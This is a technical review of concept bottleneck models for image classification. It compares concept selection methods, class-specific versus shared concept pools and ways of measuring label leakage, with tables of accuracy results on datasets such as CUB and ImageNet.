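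| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
| Average | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

Except on skin lesions, random selection was about as accurate as AnyBottle but needed more than twice as many concepts, an average of 192 instead of 85. Similar accuracy is expected because both versions keep adding concepts until they approach the teacher's accuracy, so the benefit of careful selection is a shorter list. AnyBottle's concepts were also more coherent, averaging 0.362 on a measure of how similar in content a concept's strongest image patches are, compared with 0.272 for random ones.

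The shortlist contributes to this. Applying the same scoring formula to the whole pool raised the average from 145 concepts to 191.

AnyBottle also used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the full dictionary on five of the six datasets, even counting only the probe's active features. On ISIC-7, again the exception, AnyBottle used about half as many. The probe isn't designed to use few concepts, so random selection is the more demanding comparison. Stammer and colleagues did not test CUB, so their counts can't be compared directly with LM4CV's 32 phrases for 200 species.

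Skin lesions were difficult because the classes are hard to tell apart and very unequal in size, the teacher is weak, and the autoencoder learned its patterns from everyday web images. Before selection, AnyBottle can adapt the autoencoder so that the teacher makes the same predictions from the rebuilt embeddings as from the originals. Without this step, the gap on ISIC-7 was −12.4 points, about as bad as with random selection, so a good selection rule evidently helps little if the pool lacks the right concepts.

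Even after adaptation, ISIC-7 needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of the bottleneck's own final accuracy, and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20 each needed 27 or fewer to reach 90%.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

AnyBottle selects concepts that reproduce the teacher's predictions, whether or not those predictions are well founded. Suppose dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside suspicious moles, and the teacher has learned to associate rulers with cancer. AnyBottle would then treat the patch showing the ruler as a blind spot and search for a concept to cover it. Stammer and colleagues warn that a faithful bottleneck can reproduce such a shortcut.

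They expect a short list to make shortcuts easier for people to notice. One of the concepts for ISIC-7 is "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which describes the patient's skin rather than the lesion. A doctor reading the list could ask why it is there. But the medical task, where a shortcut could do the most harm, has the longest list, with 447 concepts.

### One ordered list for several budgets

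Adding concepts one at a time also ranks them, with the most useful generally near the top. A user could then keep the first 10 or the first 30. An ordinary linear layer isn't suited to dropping the rest, because training sets its weights with all the scores present.

AnyBottle solves the problem with nested dropout. At each training step, it picks a random length l between 1 and K, sets every concept after the l-th to zero, and adjusts the layer to predict the true label from the first l. With 34 concepts, the first is used in every step and the last in only one step out of 34 on average. The layer learns to predict as well as it can from the top concepts on the list, however many are kept.

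This allows the number of concepts to vary by image. The model reads the concepts in order and stops when its confidence in one class passes a threshold. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and three on a boxer dog, but on a polar bear it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. A model that is confidently wrong will also stop early.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* fixes the order before training, using the rule that rewards information about the class and subtracts information shared with earlier picks. It then trains a separate linear layer, or head, for each of several list lengths. All the heads share one image encoder, and training adds up their losses, so the concepts at the top of the list have to serve every head. These are the accuracies on CUB:

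| Concepts used | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.94% | 63.24% | 70.33% | 71.80% | 73.21% | 73.20% |

The concepts here are annotated bird attributes that the encoder learns to predict, so the figures aren't comparable with those for CLIP phrases. A model trained only for 16 concepts reached 65.84%, which is 2.6 points higher than the model shared between all the budgets reached at that size. The order matters much more for short lists. With eight concepts, the F1 score, which balances missed birds against false matches, was about 3% in random order and 34% in the chosen order.

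The ordering rule is worse at excluding duplicates than matching pursuit, because it averages shared information over all earlier picks. After 20 picks, an exact copy of one of them is penalized by only a twentieth of its information if it shares none with the other 19. In matching pursuit with refitting, an exact copy always has a match of zero with the residual.

The published ranking for CUB also looks unreliable. An orange bill ranks second, with a value of 0.6930. A yes-or-no attribute can reach that value only if it is true of about half the photographs, but far fewer than half of the birds in CUB have orange bills. The attribute names are probably misaligned with the data.

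The Matryoshka order is mainly meant to save work for a person who corrects concepts by hand. When the researchers replaced the first 16 predicted attributes with the annotated ones, the 16-concept head reached 88.71% on CUB. The full head reached only 83.03%, because it received a mixture of corrected and uncorrected values that did not occur in its training.

On CelebA, a dataset of faces, accuracy became nearly perfect after three corrections, but this result is probably an artefact. The task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face "attractive", and "attractive" is also the first concept in the published list, so correcting it would supply the answer.

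The paper also argues that the number of corrections can grow as slowly as the logarithm of K. If each level of the list is twice as long as the one before, logarithmic growth requires the chance of needing the next level to halve from one level to the next. The measured decay factor on CUB was 0.96. If that figure applies per level, as it does in the theorem, the expected number of corrections grows roughly as K^0.95, which is almost as fast as if everything were checked.

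### Choosing concepts for each image

Any fixed order puts unusual images at a disadvantage, because the one concept that identifies a rare bird may be near the bottom of the list. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) introduces UCBM, which keeps a large vocabulary and chooses a few concepts from it for each image. UCBM finds the concepts by breaking down a trained network's features into recurring parts. These concepts don't come with text descriptions, so UCBM shows each one as a set of image crops.

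For each image, UCBM computes the similarity to every concept and subtracts that concept's learned offset. The TopK version then keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. Suppose three concepts have similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 and offsets of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.02. The results are 0.25, 0.07 and 0.18, so with k = 2 the model keeps the first and third. A linear layer with few nonzero weights makes the prediction from the resulting values.

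TopK can select different concepts for each image but always selects the same number. Two other versions keep every concept that exceeds its offset, so the number can also vary. All three had similar accuracy.

On ImageNet, the TopK version reached 79.32% accuracy using 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image, compared with 79.80% using all of them. On CUB, it reached 74.96% using 64 concepts per image, compared with 75.15% using all 200. Each experiment started from a network already trained on that dataset, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

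Schrodi and colleagues also counted the concepts that affect at least one class's total on a typical ImageNet photograph. For VLG-CBM, the count was 3,019 out of 4,300. The model averages only five nonzero weights per class, but across 1,000 classes that is enough to use most of the vocabulary.

Keeping few concepts per image also limits the accuracy that random concepts can reach. They did well when UCBM kept many per image, but their accuracy dropped quickly as that number, k, fell, while the discovered concepts remained accurate. Random words showed the same pattern with small budgets.

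Anyone auditing the whole ImageNet model still has to check all 3,000 concepts. The researchers inspected 100 of them at random and found 12 that mixed unrelated patterns. At that rate, the full vocabulary would contain about 360 such concepts.

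## Should each class have its own concepts, or should classes share one pool?

LaBo gives each of CUB's 200 species its own 50 phrases, while LM4CV uses one list of 32 phrases for all of them. Class-specific pools guarantee every class some relevant concepts, but the total number of concepts grows with the number of classes. A shared pool can stay small and shows what classes have in common, but it may lack the detail needed to tell similar species apart.

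"Class-specific" can describe how a method chooses concepts or how the model uses them. LaBo selects phrases for each species separately, but its linear layer gives every species a weight on all 10,000 phrases. Papers therefore classify it in opposite ways. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods with independent pools. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for putting all classes in one shared space.

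### What a class gains from its own phrases

Class-specific phrases help most when labelled images are scarce. Yang and colleagues start each class with higher weights on its own phrases, so LaBo has a reasonable description of a tern before it is trained on many tern images. With one labelled image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.69% for a linear probe. The two were about level with four images per class, and the probe was ahead with more.

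The starting weights also keep the explanations relevant. Yang and colleagues tried random starting weights with all the training data and had people judge the top phrases again. The share of a class's photographs that its top phrases described fell from 24.0% to 14.1%. Presumably, training had put weight on phrases that helped the prediction but didn't describe the class. However, people agreed with CLIP's best matches for these phrases more often, in 20.2% of cases instead of 14.1%.

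### Why choosing per class leaves duplicates

For N classes, LaBo in effect maximises

F(C₁) + F(C₂) + … + F(C_N),

where C₁ is the set for the first class, and so on. Nothing in this sum compares one class's phrases with another's. Adding "black cap" to the Arctic tern's set gains just as much if the common tern's set already contains it.

The discriminability term gives only partial protection. It penalises "two wings", which fits all 200 species, but a phrase that fits just five species of tern still scores well, and a language model is likely to suggest it for all five. LaBo's skin-lesion model has a more worrying duplicate. The top three phrases for melanoma include "dark brown or black in color", and the top three for melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles) include "dark brown or black color". These count as two concepts, but they mean the same thing and do little to distinguish a cancer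 from a mole.

A shared pool can remove such duplicates. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ask GPT-3 for each class's important features, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They combine the answers for all classes and drop any phrase whose text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a phrase already in the set. Wang and Paschke use the same threshold in their decision trees, but only within each branching point, so a phrase can recur elsewhere in the tree.

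Label-Free CBM ended up with 128 concepts for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 4,505 for ImageNet's 1,000, so 100 times as many classes took 35 times as many concepts. It used 211 for CUB, partly because Oikarinen and colleagues asked only about important features for that dataset. Each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights, so a CUB concept is used for 24 to 33 species on average.

Sharing may reduce accuracy when classes are similar. Using the same CLIP image encoder for both methods, Zhao and colleagues measured 58.6% on CUB for Label-Free CBM and 66.8% for LaBo. On CIFAR-100, whose classes differ more, Label-Free CBM was slightly ahead, with 68.8% against 68.1%. But LaBo also uses far more concepts and doesn't limit the number of weights per class, so sharing may not be the main reason for the gap on CUB.

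Better questions can help a shared pool include the missing details. For datasets whose classes fall into groups, Yan and colleagues give GPT-3 the names of several classes from one group and ask which visual features distinguish them. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) instead builds two concept sets, one for broad categories and one for specific classes. The first set could include "two wings" for birds in general, and the second could cover the features that distinguish each species.

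### How a few scores can separate many classes

A shared pool can contain fewer concepts than there are classes. K yes-or-no concepts allow 2ᴷ combinations of answers, so eight concepts could in principle tell 200 species apart. Because concept scores can take any value, even one concept is enough in principle.

Suppose the only concept is "long wings" and species i typically scores wᵢ on it. Give the species a weight of wᵢ and a constant of −wᵢ²/2. For an image with score s, its total is then

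wᵢs − wᵢ²/2 = s²/2 − (s − wᵢ)²/2.

The term s²/2 is the same for every species, so the species whose typical score is closest to s gets the highest total. If three species typically score 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28, the model assigns an image with a score of 0.25 to the second. The same construction works with K scores, and the model then picks the species whose list of typical scores is nearest to the image's.

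In practice, photographs of one species vary, so 200 species would overlap heavily on a single concept's score. More concepts help separate the species, but this doesn't mean a model needs one concept per class. LM4CV's results on CUB confirm that far fewer can work.

Leaving out the constants can make it impossible for the model to predict some classes. Suppose there are two scores, both measured from their averages, and four species have weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A fifth species with weights (0.2, 0.1) can never have the highest total, because its weights lie inside the square formed by the other four. In general, the model can't predict a class whose weights lie inside the convex hull of the other classes' weights, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Giving the fifth species a positive constant would let the model predict it when both scores are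 close to average.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for classes that can never be the top prediction in 150 language and translation models, which choose among thousands of words or word pieces. Only 13 models had such classes, and these were mostly rare words or word pieces. But the final layer of each model had at least 256 inputs, so the result is less reassuring for a bottleneck with 8 or 16 concepts.

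### Counting concepts across all classes

The linear layer's weights form a table with a row for each class and a column for each concept. Even when each row has only a few nonzero weights, as in VLG-CBM, the classes together can use most of the concepts.

Shalev-Shwartz, Wexler and Shashua (2011), in *ShareBoost*, therefore limited the number of columns that contain any nonzero weight. Their algorithm adds one feature at a time, as matching pursuit does. It picks the feature r with the highest value of

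Σ_q | average over images of x_r (p_q − 1[q = y]) |,

where x_r is the feature's value, p_q is the current estimate of the probability of class q (adjusted to favour clear wins), and 1[q = y] is 1 if q is the true class and 0 otherwise. The expression in brackets is the model's error for class q. Because the rule adds up the results over all classes, a feature that gains 0.01 for each of ten classes beats one that gains 0.05 for a single class. The algorithm then refits all the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it finds an accurate classifier with few shared features whenever one exists.

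An earlier method, JointBoost, lets a feature belong to any subset of the classes. Finding the best subset exactly means checking 2ᴺ possibilities for N classes, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200 classes, so JointBoost relies on approximations. Another way to avoid the full search is to ask a language model which classes a concept describes.

### Merging concepts that behave alike

The Partially Shared CBM that Zhao and colleagues propose starts from class-specific pools and merges concepts where it can. GPT-4o looks at four photographs of each class and lists the visible features. The method then refines the list in four steps:

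1. **Filter:** Keep a phrase if its four highest concept scores on images of its class average more than 0.20.
2. **Merge:** List each phrase's scores on all the images and compute the cosine similarity between these lists. Two phrases are neighbours if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Keep the phrase with the most neighbours, delete those neighbours, and repeat with the remaining phrases.
3. **Combine the classes:** Assign each kept phrase to its own classes and those of the phrases it replaced.
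4. **Cap the exclusive concepts:** Keep at most E concepts that belong to only one class, for each class. The cap doesn't affect shared concepts.

The paper's diagram of the method shows four CIFAR-10 classes and the concepts they end up with:

| Concept | Airplane | Bird | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tail" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "two wings" | yes | yes | | |
| "small size" | | yes | yes | |
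| "four legs" | | | yes | yes |
| "a fuselage" | yes | | | |
| "hooves" | | | | yes |

Each class has three concepts, so separate pools would contain 12. Suppose GPT-4o worded the shared concepts slightly differently for each class. The four tail phrases would each have three neighbours, more than any other phrase, so the algorithm would keep one of them and assign it to all four classes. Next it would merge the pairs for wings, size and legs. "A fuselage" and "hooves" have no neighbours, so they would each stay with one class, leaving six concepts in total.

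With all ten classes and a cap of one, deer and horses share "hooves" and "long neck", while cars and trucks share "headlights" and "side mirrors". "Horizontal stabilizers" belongs only to airplanes and "a beak" only to birds. The result is compact, but "a tail", "long tail" and "wagging tail" all remain as separate concepts, and "a tail" covers both dogs and airplanes, whose tails are very different.

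The merging thresholds, between 0.9996 and 0.9999, seem extreme. They have to be high because CLIP scores are all positive and vary little, which makes any two lists of scores look similar. If two phrases both have an average score of 0.22 and a standard deviation of σ, and their scores have a correlation of r, the similarity is

(0.22² + rσ²) / (0.22² + σ²).

With σ = 0.01, even two uncorrelated phrases have a similarity of 0.998, and passing the lowest threshold requires a correlation of about 0.81. With σ = 0.004, however, uncorrelated phrases reach 0.99967, so the method could merge unrelated phrases just because their scores hardly vary. Subtracting each phrase's average score first would avoid this, because the formula would then give the ordinary correlation.

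The method uses the filter's threshold both to choose phrases and, together with the image's class, to decide which training images to label as showing a concept. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 76.20% to 78.35%, although the average number of concepts fell only from 548 to 545. Better labels are therefore a more likely reason for the gain than better phrases. At 0.30, only 145 concepts remained and accuracy fell to 57.55%.

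### How much should stay exclusive?

Zhao and colleagues built independent, partially shared and globally shared pools within the same system. The partially shared version had the highest accuracy and the best score on their combined measure, which penalises large vocabularies. This is a fairer test than comparing LaBo with Label-Free CBM, whose concepts and training differ in many ways. Independent pools were less accurate even though they should contain more concepts, since none are merged. But merging changes the number of concepts as well as which classes share them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

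They also varied E, the cap on exclusive concepts per class, from zero to eight. Average accuracy rose sharply when the cap increased from zero to one and levelled off after two. The combined measure was highest with a cap of one.

The four-class example suggests why the first exclusive concept matters so much. Without "a fuselage" and "hooves", only "small size" would distinguish an airplane from a bird or a horse from a dog. But raising the cap from zero to one can also add as many as 200 concepts on CUB. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether adding the same number of shared concepts would have helped as much.

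The best cap also depends on the dataset and the image encoder. In the main results with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the cap was five exclusive concepts per class on six of the 11 datasets and one on four others, including CUB. With ViT-L/14, the cap was zero on the flower dataset.

### The same attributes with different values

Zhang and colleagues' model, ALBM, describes every class by the same attributes, such as size, head and colour, but gives each class its own value for each attribute. For the sooty albatross, the colour is "dark grey".

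ALBM also makes each class rely only on its own concepts. If s_{j,a} is the score for class j's description of attribute a, the total for class j is

Σ_a w_{j,a} s_{j,a},

where training sets the weights w_{j,a}. Zhang and colleagues argue that this prevents spurious cues, such as recognising a tiger by the jungle behind it. In an ordinary linear layer, the tiger's total could include "jungle" even if the phrase came from another class.

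GPT-4o finds the attributes by summarising the kinds of features that LaBo's phrases mention, then fills in any values that a class lacks. This gives 37 attributes for CUB and 55 for ImageNet. The CUB model needs 7,400 descriptions, not many fewer than LaBo's 10,000. But a reader has only 37 kinds of feature to learn, and the final layer has only 7,400 weights. It would need 1.48 million if every species had a weight on every description.

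Shared attributes also make it possible to add a class without retraining. ALBM describes the new class by the same attributes and sets its weights to an average of the existing classes' weights, counting classes with similar names more. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on some of the classes in each dataset, with 16 images per class, and testing on both those classes and the rest. The table shows average accuracy over nine datasets.

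| Version | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| No trained weights | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| Trained weights | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| Trained weights and image features for each attribute | 77.2% | 58.2% |

Borrowing weights added only 2.3 points on new classes, so most of the accuracy on those classes comes from CLIP's ability to match the descriptions. Fine distinctions transfer especially poorly. On CUB, the full model reached 91.9% on the species it was trained on but only 27.8% on new ones.

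Avoiding spurious cues is also a weaker reason to give each class its own concepts than it seems. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of a spurious cue is LaBo's top phrase for carnations, "national flower of Spain and Monaco". GPT-3 presumably wrote that phrase for carnations, so limiting each class to its own concepts would not remove it. Asking only about visible attributes might, but some of ALBM's attributes can also let in spurious cues. One of ALBM's top three concepts for baby back ribs comes from the attribute "surroundings" and mentions coleslaw and baked beans.

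ALBM's descriptions can also repeat across classes. The black-footed albatross and the Laysan albatross both have a top concept that begins "medium to large seabird with a wingspan ranging". The attributes for a dataset of cat and dog breeds include "breed", so a description of that attribute could come close to naming the class.

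## Do class-specific concepts quietly encode the class label?

When a concept belongs to a single class, its score can easily become a detector for that class, even though the concept is named after a visible feature. If the score for "black cap" actually measures how much a bird looks like an Arctic tern, the bottleneck may classify well, but its explanations will be wrong. This is label leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class beyond the feature it is named after.

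Information about the class label can enter through the wording of a phrase, CLIP's scoring, the selection of concepts, or the labels that some methods use to train their concept detectors. The evidence is strongest for these training labels, which is also where researchers have tested class-specific pools directly.

### How to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information. If cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it and y the class, the concept's leakage is

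max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

I(cᵢ; y) is the information that the real feature gives about the class, I(ĉᵢ; y) is the information that the score gives about the class, and H(y) is the information needed to name the class. The measure counts only the amount by which I(ĉᵢ; y) exceeds I(cᵢ; y).

Suppose there are four equally common species, two of them with black caps. Identifying the species takes two bits of information, and knowing whether the bird has a black cap provides one. Suppose also that the "black cap" score is always 0.9 for Arctic terns, 0.7 for common terns, 0.3 for herring gulls and 0.1 for white pelicans. The score identifies the species exactly, so it carries two bits, and the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Counting every score above 0.5 as "has a cap" still gives 100% concept accuracy, so that metric doesn't reveal the leak.

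Parisini and colleagues found the same thing in trained models. On a small synthetic dataset, two models had similar accuracy on both concepts (99.3% and 99.5%) and classes (99.0% and 99.1%). When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on true values. The second did 30 points worse because its final layer had relied on extra information in the predicted concept scores. Across models trained on CUB, the leakage measure correlated at 0.72 with this kind of drop in accuracy.

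The measure needs true concept labels for individual images. These don't exist for the thousands of phrases that a language model writes, so most evidence about class-specific pools comes from less direct tests.

### Names that survive a text filter

LaBo removes class names by string matching, so other names for a class can get through. In its finished bottleneck for flowers, one of the top three concepts for the tiger lily is "scientific name is lilium columbianum". The barbeton daisy's top three include "named after the city of barberton" and a misspelled scientific name that belongs to the dandelion. One of the top three for the Boeing 737-200 is "first 737 to be equipped with winglets".

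None of these phrases describes something a person could check in a photograph. CLIP may still score them usefully, because it learned from images and their captions, which often contain scientific names and aircraft models.

To measure how much the filter hurts performance, Yang and colleagues left the class names in. They used 16 training images per class and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

| Dataset | Class names removed | Class names kept |
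|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.29% | 37.53% |
| Food-101 | 76.04% | 77.83% |
| Flower | 92.37% | 93.18% |
| DTD (textures) | 64.78% | 65.37% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 80.07% | 80.10% |

Keeping the class names raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. This could mean class names add little to good descriptions, or that the filtered phrases already contain most of the same information. With so many concepts per dataset, the linear layer could also recover much of the image embedding regardless of the phrases' content, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

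A phrase can also resemble a class name without sharing any of its words. Yang and colleagues plotted CLIP's text embeddings of ImageNet's class names and of the top concept for each class. Concepts from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia overlapped more with the class names than GPT-3's did. Yang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why the human-written text gave slightly higher accuracy in some settings but seemed less interpretable. A filter based on text embeddings might therefore catch phrases that string matching misses, but it could also remove good descriptions of distinctive features.

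Asking a language model to avoid class names helps only if it also avoids close substitutes. De Santis and colleagues show an example where Label-Free CBM predicts "bridegroom" and one of its leading concepts is "groom". In another example, the concept "cancer" contributes most to a diagnosis of melanoma.

### CLIP scores that follow the class

Even a well-worded phrase can leak the class label if CLIP responds to the kind of object the phrase suggests. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) call this concept hallucination in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. For example, CLIP might give a bird photograph a high score for "beak" even when the beak is out of view.

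The test for whether class-specific concepts encode the class label uses a concept closely linked to one class and absent from another. It compares three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. For each combination, it draws images at random ten times. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images of the first class scored higher without the concept than with it.

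| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

On CUB, removing the concept but keeping the class raised the average score by 0.03, while then changing the class lowered it by 2.88. The score was no better than chance at distinguishing same-class images with the concept from those without it. Failure rates were slightly lower on the other datasets, but class still affected the score far more than the concept did.

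The concepts in this test were parts such as wings, columns and paws, not class-specific phrases from a language model. LaBo uses such phrases and scores them with CLIP in the same way, and they may leak more about the class. A hallucinated "tail" reveals little about which class is in the picture because it suggests hundreds of classes, while "small white bird with a black cap" suggests only a few.

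Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a partial remedy called CHILI. A CLIP score is approximately a sum of contributions from different patches of the image, so CHILI is designed to separate the concept's contributions from those of its surroundings and keep only the concept's. They report that this reduces a concept bottleneck's accuracy only slightly.

### Why selection favours class indicators

LaBo's discriminability term favors features found in only one species, but it also favors phrases that CLIP treats as another name for the species. These phrases often score higher because real features aren't visible in every photograph. Suppose there are three species and only Arctic terns have a red bill, which is visible in 60% of their photographs. CLIP gives a phrase describing the bill a similarity score of 0.26 when the bill is visible and 0.20 otherwise. It gives a phrase that works as another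 name for Arctic terns 0.26 on every photograph of an Arctic tern and 0.20 on every photograph of another bird.

| Phrase | Average for Arctic tern | Average for each other species | D + log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bill | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.0031 |
| Follows the species | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.0080 |

The phrase that doesn't depend on the bill scores about two and a half times as high. Discriminability depends only on each class's average score, so it can't distinguish between a feature that is sometimes hidden and a weaker match to the species.

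This may help explain why people agreed with CLIP's best matches less often for concepts LaBo selected than for concepts selected at random. Selecting by classification accuracy has a similar bias, as seen in the car badges LM4CV chose. A shared pool doesn't remove the bias, but a small one limits it, because with 32 concepts and 200 species, most concepts have to help separate several species.

### Labels that make a class detector

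LaBo takes its concept scores directly from CLIP, whereas VLG-CBM trains a layer to predict concepts. To create the training labels, Srivastava and colleagues ask a language model to list concepts for each class. They then use an object detector to check each image only for the concepts listed for its class. Every other concept gets the label 0, even if it is visible in the image.

Here is what happens if the language model lists "black cap" for Arctic terns but forgets it for common terns, which also have one:

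| Photograph | Cap visible? | Label in VLG-CBM | Label if every image is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic tern 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Arctic tern 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Common tern 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Common tern 2 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Herring gull 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Herring gull 2 | no | 0 | 0 |

The VLG-CBM column records whether each bird is an Arctic tern. A network that learned to recognise black caps would get both common terns wrong. To fit the labels, it has to learn some other difference between the two species, such as the bill or the legs, under the name "black cap".

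The general rule is

label of concept j = 1[y ∈ C_j] × d_j(x),

where C_j is the set of classes that list the concept, 1[y ∈ C_j] is 1 if the image's class is among them and 0 otherwise, and d_j(x) is 1 if the detector finds the concept in the image. If only one class lists a concept, a positive label guarantees that class. The detector's answer still makes a difference within the class, because an Arctic tern with its head out of view should get a 0. But if the detector finds the concept in every image it checks, the label is simply the class.

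Partially Shared CBM uses the same rule, but with a CLIP score above 0.20 in place of the detector. Zhao and colleagues mention leakage as a possible weakness of independent pools, but their labels also depend on the class. Merging concepts makes each positive label less revealing, since a concept shared by five species narrows the choice to those five instead of one. A combination of shared concepts can still identify a class. In their four-class example, "two wings" belongs to airplanes and birds, and "small size" to birds and dogs, so an image labelled with both must show a bird.

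*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a related flaw in the usual human labels for CUB. The standard version for concept models, from Koh and colleagues, keeps 112 of the 312 attributes and gives every photograph of a species the same label for each attribute, based on the majority answer across that species' photographs. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all 112 labels right without detecting any of the attributes.

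### Nonsense names for class detectors

De Santis and colleagues tested this labelling on CUB by having the object detector search for nonsense phrases, such as "bird pizza", instead of the real concept names. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to species the same. Every phrase included the word "bird", which made the detector more likely to find something.

Accuracy was measured at different values of the Number of Contributing Concepts, the average number of concepts needed to explain 95% of a class's total. The original network, without a concept bottleneck, had an accuracy of 76.67%. VLG-CBM came close to this with about 1.5 contributing concepts, whether the names were nonsense or real.

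The random-bottleneck theorem can't explain this result, because it relies on many directions, and here one or two concepts were enough. Limiting the number of weights per class, which Srivastava and colleagues propose to control leakage, doesn't rule out a bottleneck made of class detectors, because such a bottleneck needs only one weight per class.

De Santis and colleagues then checked every concept on every image, regardless of class. Accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names, and again depended on how many concepts contributed. With five contributing concepts, accuracy with real names was 69.12%. Real names did only slightly better than random names when few concepts contributed.

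This is the most direct evidence about class-specific pools, because only the labelling rule changed. The image network had already been trained to recognise the CUB species, which probably made class detectors easier to learn. The effect might be smaller with a general-purpose network, but the original labelling would still reward class detectors.

Removing the class condition did not make the concepts good. When the corrected model predicted the object detector's labels on new images, its average area under the ROC curve was only 62.03%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. The detector may be unreliable on fine details of birds, which would make its labels hard to learn. Random names also remained far more accurate than guessing, so some class information still reached the final layer.

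### A comparison whose ranking changes with the dataset

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared leakage in LaBo, Label-Free CBM and VLG-CBM. They gave all three the same human-written concepts on each dataset so they could compare the models' scores with human labels.

Their measure starts with the concepts that should reveal least about the class:

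1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. For the first ℓ concepts, train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. A positive gap means that the model's scores reveal more about the class than the real features do.
4. Repeat for every ℓ, count negative gaps as 0, and average.
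5. Divide by the largest value this average could have, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

The table includes an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the human labels.

| Dataset | LaBo | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (computer-generated objects) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

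VLG-CBM had the least leakage on Shapes3d and the most of the three on CelebA. On Shapes3d, where the task was to say whether the picture showed a red pill, its F1 score was only 0.52, so its concepts carried little information of any kind. This makes its low leakage there less impressive. Label-Free CBM scored 0.96 on the same task, with much more leakage.

The values near zero on CUB are hard to interpret. If Debole and colleagues used the standard 112 attributes with one set of labels per species, enough true attribute values would identify the species, and the model's scores could hardly reveal more about it, however they were computed. The ranking in step 1 is also questionable for CUB, because a correlation requires numbers and the 200 species are numbered arbitrarily.

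The study doesn't test class-specific pools, since every model used one fixed vocabulary. The fixed vocabulary also excludes phrases containing disguised names and any effect of LaBo's selection. The study shows that CLIP scores can leak even when people wrote the concepts, and that a method's result on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

### How much CUB's attributes can explain

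Saralajew and colleagues tested how accurately the 112 CUB attributes could identify a species without leakage. They trained three kinds of classifier on the original human answers for each photograph, and the best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. Using the same attributes but trained on the species-level labels, a standard concept bottleneck reached 72.64%, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, reached 76.91%.

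The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. Only one paid worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a score can express how curved a beak is, unlike a yes-or-no answer. Yan and colleagues got 47.38% with all 312 attributes, so using more of them also helps. Still, the gap is large enough that the rest of the accuracy needs explaining.

The species-level labels match annotators' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, and about 84% even when the annotators were certain. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82%. The standard bottleneck reached 94.78%, so it must have predicted features typical of the species even where the annotator had not recorded them.

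The researchers then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They trained each version on concept labels alone and fitted a linear classifier to its scores.

| Largest area behind a concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
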